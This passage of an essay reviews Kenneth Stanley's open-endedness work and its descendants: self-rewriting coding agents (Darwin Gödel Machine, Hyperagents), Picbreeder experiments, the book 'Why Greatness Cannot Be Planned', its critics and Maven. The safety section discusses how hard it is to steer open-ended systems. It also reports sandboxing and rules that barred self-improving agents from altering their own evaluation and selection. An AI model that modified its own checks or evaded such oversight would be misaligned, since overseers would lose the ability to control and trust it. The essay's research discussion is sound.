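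Hughes and colleagues draw on Stanley's work more for their definition of open-endedness than for their argument about ASI. They cite four of his publications for informal definitions and compare the four conditions with their own requirements at length, treating learnability, for example, as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. They cite *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* for stepping stones and Stanley and Soros's 2016 talk for the worry that open-endedness is subjective. In the argument about ASI, they rely on Meredith Morris and colleagues for what ASI is, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues for the shortage of data, and the physicist David Deutsch for how knowledge grows. The 2017 essay had already suggested, more tentatively, that open-endedness might be a prerequisite for AI.

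The argument has a gap between its second and third steps because they assume different observers. Hughes and colleagues want an ASI that is open-ended for humans, but foundation models fail the test for an observer who can model their entire training data, which no human can do. They admit that a model may look open-ended to people with limited memories, and that changing the model's prompt weakens the reasoning further. The second step is also doubtful by their own definition. If an ASI's inventions became too hard for people to understand, they would no longer be learnable, and the system would stop being open-ended for humans while remaining superhuman.

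Hughes and colleagues also predicted that progress from scaling up passive data alone would soon level off. AI as a whole has kept progressing. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and that Anthropic's Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in eleven days, largely on its own. These successes do not refute the prediction, because AI companies stopped relying on passive data alone. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where a computer can check answers easily, which lets a system learn from many attempts. This resembles the loop of proposing and testing that Hughes and colleagues recommended. Gangloff's examples are further from Stanley's ideas, because both pursued a fixed goal.

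### Language models as mutators and judges

Evolutionary algorithms have always had trouble changing programs, because a random edit usually breaks the code. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), which Lehman, Stanley and four colleagues wrote at OpenAI, replaced random edits with edits generated by a language model. The model has learned from changes that human programmers made, so its edits tend to be sensible. Combined with MAP-Elites, it produced large numbers of programs that build simulated walking robots. Hughes and colleagues cite this paper when they propose using language models to vary programs, and AlphaEvolve later used language models for this too.

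A system that can produce endless variations also needs a way to decide which are worth keeping. OMNI (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting and trains an agent on those. This keeps the agent from training on endless trivial variations of tasks it can already do.

Gangloff tested how well such a judge agrees with mathematicians. He took theorems from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and recorded which ones its contributors had marked as main results, put on curated lists or referred to by a name. He tried to predict these choices with a language model from 2024 and with features a computer can calculate, such as the length of the proof and how many layers of earlier results it builds on. The scores below give the chance that a chosen theorem ranks above an unchosen one from the same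 field of mathematics, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Both together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model was also given the proof, it predicted main results and named theorems as well as the features did, and curated lists better. Gangloff attributes its advantage on curated lists to the information it has about which results mathematicians teach and survey. The tastes behind the three kinds of choice also overlapped considerably. A single set of feature weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for each.

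Definitions were much harder. The features scored 0.609 and the language model 0.549, barely better than guessing, while a measure of how often later work used the definition scored 0.677. For theorems, later use added nothing. This fits Stanley's idea of a stepping stone, whose value becomes clear only after it has led to something else, and it suggests that OMNI-style judges may be weakest at recognizing stepping stones, where they would matter most. Cao and Yang describe a similar difficulty, the verifier gap, in which a new concept such as entropy can change what counts as a good answer, so the old standards cannot measure its full value. However, Gangloff's study measures which existing results mathematicians single out, sometimes for teaching purposes, not how they would judge a machine's new ideas.

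### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Zhang and Clune helped to build, keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. It picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the result and stores promising versions as starting points for more changes. The language model stays the same. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

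The Darwin Gödel Machine still follows a fixed, human-written procedure for deciding what an agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that the agent can rewrite. Their system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, where its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. They then tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing a reward function, the scoring rule by which a simulated robot learns a movement. The table shows median test scores from five runs.

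| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting scores of zero exaggerate the gains on paper decisions, because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the archive is necessary, but the version without one always continued from its newest agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent. Comparison with a search that kept only the best agent so far would better test Stanley's claim that weak candidates are worth storing.

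The evidence that the system learned how to improve is stronger. Zhang and colleagues froze the improvement procedure and moved agents from these jobs to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds the median score rose from 0 to 0.630, while the original starting agent made no progress. Moving only the improvement procedure worked almost as well, with a gain of 0.620. The evolved procedures included a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with self-improvement switched back on, a fresh agent reached 0.610 and a transferred one 0.640, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, and that their tasks, language models and selection rule stayed fixed.

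*Hyperagents* cites the 2017 essay for the meaning of open-endedness. Stanley is not one of its authors, but Zhang and Clune are, and they had worked with him on OMNI.

### Recursive and Lila Sciences

Two companies now build on this research. Recursive Superintelligence launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. Its co-founders include Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Hughes. In a launch statement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation".

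Recursive's published results are more conventional than that. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that its system cut the record time for training a small language model to a set standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The company chose such tasks partly because they have clear metrics. In October it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. The company says an automated system called the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part of Flint, from the training data to the network design (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). The Eureka Machine proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. The research is automated, but its objectives, a faster training run and a better coding model, are still fixed. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that opened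 its own laboratory for self-improving AI in 2026, also describes its designs as open-ended.

Stanley runs the nine-person open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, which includes Lehman, D'Ambrosio and Joel Simon, the creator of Artbreeder. Lila wants AI to carry out science in automated laboratories, and the team's projects include new mRNA therapies and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. Simon is working on software that records a language model's earlier ideas and asks for different ones, which is close to novelty search using a language model. Lila announced in September 2026 that the team would release a set of papers that autumn, along with a white paper on generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, exploring how models represent them and automating the whole research cycle. It is not clear whether any of these had appeared by early December.

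### Steering a process built to surprise

Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman raised the safety problem in a 2020 paper subtitled "Tensions Between Control and Creativity". Engineers can change how an ordinary learning program behaves by adjusting its objective, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective to adjust, and its output is unpredictable by design.

Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system might invent something harmful, or take dangerous actions while exploring. They hope reinforcement learning methods can help, such as penalising an agent for large side effects. They also warn that people might lose the ability to understand what the system makes, and suggest tools that explain a model's inner workings, or systems designed to teach their observers. To steer the search, they propose keeping people involved, as Picbreeder did, and having the system point out unexpected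 results. They add that society may need to change its rules quickly as new inventions appear.

These are mostly suggestions for research. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively without making it less open-ended. Picbreeder is only partly reassuring as a model, because its users could judge a picture at a glance, while a new drug or a thousand lines of code takes much longer to judge. In 2017, Stanley, Lehman and Soros made the more speculative suggestion that it might be easier to create an artificial world in which cooperation evolves than to write human values down as a formula. Evolution produced parasites as well as human kindness, so this would need a good deal of control over that world.

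As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments without general internet access, limited their computing resources, logged every change and kept people overseeing the experiments. They also stopped the agents from changing how the system tested them or chose which ones to develop further. They acknowledge that this restriction made the experiments safer but the system less able to modify itself, and that such safeguards may become harder to maintain as self-improving systems grow more capable.

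## The case against objectives and the public discussion of serendipity

In their popular book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the lessons of Picbreeder and novelty search to science, education and everyday ambition. They complain that "we rarely question the value of framing all our pursuits with objectives", in a passage quoted in FoAM's reading notes on the book.

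### The argument of the book

The argument has four steps:

1. **Distant achievements need stepping stones.** ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, used over 18,000 vacuum tubes, so nobody could have built it before vacuum tubes existed.
2. **The stepping stones seldom resemble the achievement.** Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. Human intelligence had something like a flatworm among its ancestors.
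3. **Measured progress therefore misleads.** Breeding bacteria according to their scores on an IQ test would never produce intelligence, because the early steps towards intelligence don't show up as intelligence.
4. **People should collect what is interesting.** Nobody can tell in advance which results will lead to a distant goal, so it is better to follow up the ones that seem promising in themselves.

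Stanley and Lehman exempt modest goals from their case against objectives. In *Why Greatness Can't be Planned*, a summary of their book, Clark gives small efficiency gains and minor product upgrades as examples. In *Review Essay* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger kingcnut extends the exemption to the moon landings, which look like an ambitious goal that people reached by aiming at it. NASA faced unknowns, but it could break much of the task into engineering problems. Nobody could do that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. A goal is modest in this sense if the remaining steps are fairly clear, however impressive the result.

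The third step is the weakest. A vacuum tube looks nothing like a computer, but an engineer who knew that computers need fast switches might have seen its value. Measured progress misleads when people don't yet know what the goal requires. This is usually the case for very distant goals, but it is hard to test because nobody can rerun the history of technology with different aims.

### Breeding known pictures on purpose

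Picbreeder's history is easier to rerun. Woolley and Stanley's *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011) describes their attempt to evolve known images by rewarding resemblance. They used the site's own software on six target images and measured resemblance by comparing the brightness of each point and the change from one point to the next. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

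| Target | Successful runs | Average generations (successful runs) | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in new network | Connections in original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

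A failed attempt to evolve the skull went through about 4.5 million images, while the original on Picbreeder took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100. This comparison overstates Picbreeder's advantage because the 1,100 images include only the line that led to the skull, not the sessions that led elsewhere. Woolley and Stanley also chose the skull as a target after somebody had found it, and Picbreeder produced it only once.

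Woolley and Stanley reply that Picbreeder deserves credit for regularly producing interesting pictures, whichever ones they are. They point out that natural evolution has never produced the same organism in separate lineages either. This is a good defence of Picbreeder as a source of interesting pictures, but it is little help to somebody who needs a particular picture, such as a skull.

People with a target in mind seem to struggle too. Woolley and Stanley report that such users often found the site frustrating. In his 2015 review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the evolutionary biologist Harold de Vladar describes trying to breed a flower while ignoring everything else that caught his eye, and giving up after more than two hundred clicks.

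But aiming at a particular picture sometimes works. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and left only five connection weights to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, also cite a 2019 study by Adam Gaier, Alexander Asteroth and Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which quality diversity helped a search reach known Picbreeder images. A search with a target can still benefit from keeping odd intermediate results.

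### The same skull from a different network

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error. It can reproduce the skull almost perfectly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues, including Clune, Lehman and Stanley, first rearranged the skull's irregular network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to give the right colour at every point.

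The training failed on the original, irregular network, so the rearrangement mattered. The training also succeeded on networks built only from the simple units common in modern AI, so it did not depend on Picbreeder's unusual mixture of functions. The 2011 failure was therefore specific to one kind of search, and at least one goal-directed method can reach the skull.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the copy only appears equivalent to the Picbreeder network, because it produces the right picture in a disorderly way. They examined both networks by turning each neuron's output into an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and different neurons handle the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained copy shows irregular patches through twelve layers and becomes symmetrical only in the final output.

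They also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights open and close the mouth, and another makes an eye wink. In the copy, every weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way. They call the copy's representation *fractured* and *entangled*, or a *fractured entangled representation*, because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several unconnected pieces, and because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

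They explain the difference by the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in the training favored learning symmetry first.

Stanley's concern about disorder predates the success of gradient descent. Even the successful runs in 2011 produced networks much larger than the originals, as the table shows, and Woolley and Stanley saw this as a hidden drawback of objectives. Since those runs used NEAT, NEAT alone cannot explain why the Picbreeder networks are so orderly.

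Still, Kumar and colleagues studied only three Picbreeder images in depth and judged the disorder largely by eye. The absence of an objective may not be why Picbreeder's networks were less disordered. Its users always chose among mutated images, so a network whose mutations looked good had a better chance of leaving descendants. Gradient descent optimized only for reproducing the exact picture, regardless of how changing a weight would affect it. Kumar and colleagues accept that the causes are not fully understood, and that gradient descent might produce less disorder if researchers used it to search for novelty.

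Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for example, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they reply that more training may have hidden the disorder without removing it. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, and only evidence from inside the models could.

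### AI agents in place of users

Earle and colleagues, including Kumar and Sebastian Risi, a former collaborator of Stanley's, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that can interpret images as well as text. The agents had no target. In each session, an agent could start afresh or branch from one of 100 images sampled from the shared archive. It bred images for 20 generations, then published one and gave it a title. Other instances of the model rated the published images.

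Earle and colleagues ran each version of the experiment six times, with different random seeds and 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published on the original site. Recall measures how closely an archive's images match 1,824 names of common objects. Visual and semantic coverage measure how widely the images and their captions vary, and tree balance measures how evenly the family tree branches.

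| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Single agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The single agent's images were barely more varied than random ones. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary of the study, explains that the agents kept returning to the same kinds of image and refining them. Some archives filled with foxes and fishbones. When agents could see their previous ten steps, several runs produced many images of soda-can tops, and the companion website shows one run whose top-rated images were all can tops with perfect scores.

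For the 1,000-personality version, a language model wrote a thousand short personality descriptions, and each session used one at random. This raised semantic coverage slightly above the human level. However, 10 to 20 per cent of the images in these large groups were noisy patterns that meant nothing to a person but scored very well for semantic coverage. The apparent match with human users is therefore partly due to a flaw in the measure.

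The agents had no objective and still got stuck, so removing the objective is not enough. This result fits the fourth step of the book's argument, which depends on somebody's sense of what is interesting, but it counts against the simpler advice to stop setting goals.

The agents also bred a car. Its published ancestors included a chrome bird, a driver's seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of the agents' stepping stones were clearly related to cars. A similar car on the original site came from a face, an eye and a frog. One agent-bred skull supports Kumar and colleagues, because it changed more smoothly than the gradient-descent copy when a weight changed. However, its weights did not control separate features as neatly as those of the human-bred skull.

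### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. In November 2026 Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof on 20 November, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had openly pursued a proof for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude found one by working directly toward that goal.

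Stanley and Lehman could answer that the goal had become modest by 2026, since Alpöge started with an approach. He says he guided the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But mathematicians had no agreed list of remaining steps like the one NASA could draw up for the Moon. If a goal counts as modest simply because somebody has reached it, no success could be evidence against the book.

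A better answer is that the stepping stones were developed for other purposes. Riemann's function depends on complex numbers, which sixteenth-century algebraists used to solve cubic equations. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for machine translation. The goal of proving the hypothesis would not have led anyone in 1859 to work on translation.

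Other steps did resemble the goal. In 1914 G. H. Hardy proved that infinitely many of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and in 1942 Atle Selberg proved that a positive share of them do. The new proof is in a form that a computer can check, so researchers can trace which earlier results it uses. Tracing them would show how much the proof relies on work aimed at the hypothesis, but not why people did the other work.

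The history therefore supports the claim that nobody can plan the whole route to a very distant goal. But mathematicians could not know when enough stepping stones would be in place, so somebody had to keep trying, and the history is not a reason to give up the goal. It also provides little evidence about measured progress, because a proof checker tests whether each step is valid but does not measure how much of the proof is left.

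### What reviewers objected to

Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* criticises Stanley for generalising from one neat finding. The book keeps returning to Picbreeder and evolution, and it asserts, without trying to show it, that penicillin and computers came from open-ended exploration. De Vladar also finds the book one-sided and thinks it stretches a toy model to cover very large issues. He adds that its thesis is hard to refute because every invention has stepping stones of some kind, but he still believes Stanley and Lehman are "largely right".

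Stanley answers the charge of cherry-picking examples by saying that the car image was typical. Quanta Magazine reports that he found the same pattern in nearly all the interesting images he traced. This helps answer the charge for Picbreeder, but not for examples such as penicillin. Showing that exploration works better than planning would also require counting the explorations that found nothing.

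A comment under the LessWrong review *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* points out that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, solves mazes efficiently while aiming at the exit. A* keeps a list of partly explored routes and extends the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left, so it can go back to another route when one hits a dead end. The deceptive maze therefore defeats a search that keeps only its current best candidates, but not every search with a goal. In Stanley and Lehman's defence, A* needs a useful estimate of the remaining distance, and nobody has one for a distant invention.

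Another possible objection is that novelty is an objective too, since novelty search also scores candidates and favours the highest. But the novelty score changes with every discovery and doesn't measure distance to a fixed goal. Stanley and Lehman similarly treat survival and reproduction as constraints on evolution, not as its objective. In practice, though, novelty could easily become a target. If a university paid researchers for each unusual paper, many would probably write unusual but useless ones.

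Somebody also has to decide which discoveries are worth keeping. The Atomic Object reviewer points out that people lack the time and money to try every stepping stone, and that the book offers little guidance on which to choose beyond interestingness.

### Public money

This last problem matters most when taxpayers fund the research. Stanley and Lehman criticise funders and universities for judging research by agreed measures. They argue that asking experts to agree on the most interesting idea removes the ideas they disagree about, some of which would have been stepping stones. Kingcnut cites Peter Higgs in support, who in 1964 predicted the particle now named after him and later said that he would not be productive enough for today's academic system.

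The obvious worry about research without objectives is that it will be wasteful. In a University of Central Florida (UCF) profile, Stanley replies that people treat objectives as "a security blanket that will protect us from risk", but that a clear objective does not make uncertain research any safer. He and Lehman also respond to fears of junk science, saying that experts can recognise it without a set of rules.

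Trusting experts to spot junk is in some tension with distrusting their agreement about what is best. The two are compatible if experts reject only the worst proposals and do not rank the rest, much as an organism has to survive but need not be the best at anything. Funders could also audit how researchers spent the money and what they found, without making them predict their discoveries. Such audits would not satisfy a government that has to choose between funding a speculative project and funding a hospital.

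### From FiveThirtyEight to Machine Learning Street Talk

The idea of useful accidents is much older than the book. Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in the eighteenth century from a Persian tale, *The Three Princes of Serendip*, whose heroes keep finding, by accident and good judgement, things they were not looking for. Stanley added experiments in which a search without a goal beat a search with one, and these experiments gave journalists something new to report.

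In July 2015 Christie Aschwanden wrote about Stanley for FiveThirtyEight after meeting him by chance at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. According to a passage quoted in Wei's *Why greatness cannot be planned*, Stanley told her that her chaotic way of writing was ideal for creative work. The Santa Fe Institute's *Evolution of digital images offers insights into creativity and inspiration* (2015) quotes her as having "gained a little more faith in my messy methods".

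Harvard Business Review published Andrew Smart's article on the same theme, *How Overfocusing on Goals Can Hold Us Back*, in March 2016, and IEEE Spectrum's *Planning for greatness* (2016) introduced the book to engineers. Watson (2018), in *How Chasing After Nothing Accelerates Innovation*, describes how his team at X, Google's former research laboratory, uses failed ideas as starting points for new ones. The team turns to engineering only when a promising idea has emerged, which is close to the book's exemption for modest goals. He also says that leaders must prove they are spending resources wisely. He doesn't claim that the book led the team to adopt its method, so his article is better evidence that the book appealed to people in the industry than that it changed what they did.

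Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast on AI, has interviewed Stanley several times. Its host, Tim Scarfe, and the mathematician Jeremy Budd write that his book and their first interview with him opened up "a whole new intellectual world". In their long essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, January 2026), they accept that too much control can prevent discovery, but add that creativity needs constraints and a good understanding of how earlier ideas developed. They give the example of Percy Spencer, who noticed that a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket and went on to invent the microwave oven because, as a radar engineer, he knew enough to understand what had happened.

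Budd and Scarfe think the 2025 paper on disordered networks explains creativity more deeply than the book does. Ten months before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, they also remarked that it may not matter whether an AI theorem prover cares about the hypothesis.

### Maven

Stanley also tried to build serendipity into a social network, Maven, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Maven had no likes or follower counts, and its users followed interests instead of people. According to ETCentric's *New Social Network Maven Favors Serendipity Over Followers*, an AI system identified the interests each post touched on and showed them to readers, who could then follow new ones. A post about beekeeping and architecture, for example, might lead a beekeeper to architecture. ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?* presented the network as a response to the abuse and stress of other platforms.

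Maven's backers included Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Maven opened quietly in January 2024 and launched publicly in May. Stanley stepped down that August because, according to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, the company could not achieve the growth investors wanted. He still believed in its mission.

A social network needs many users, and chance encounters are rarer when few people post. This explains Maven's trouble more simply than a conflict between a project without objectives and an investor's objective. Many start-ups fail to grow, so Maven's trouble is weak evidence about whether Stanley is right about discovery. It does show that he still had to meet measures of progress when he needed outside funding.
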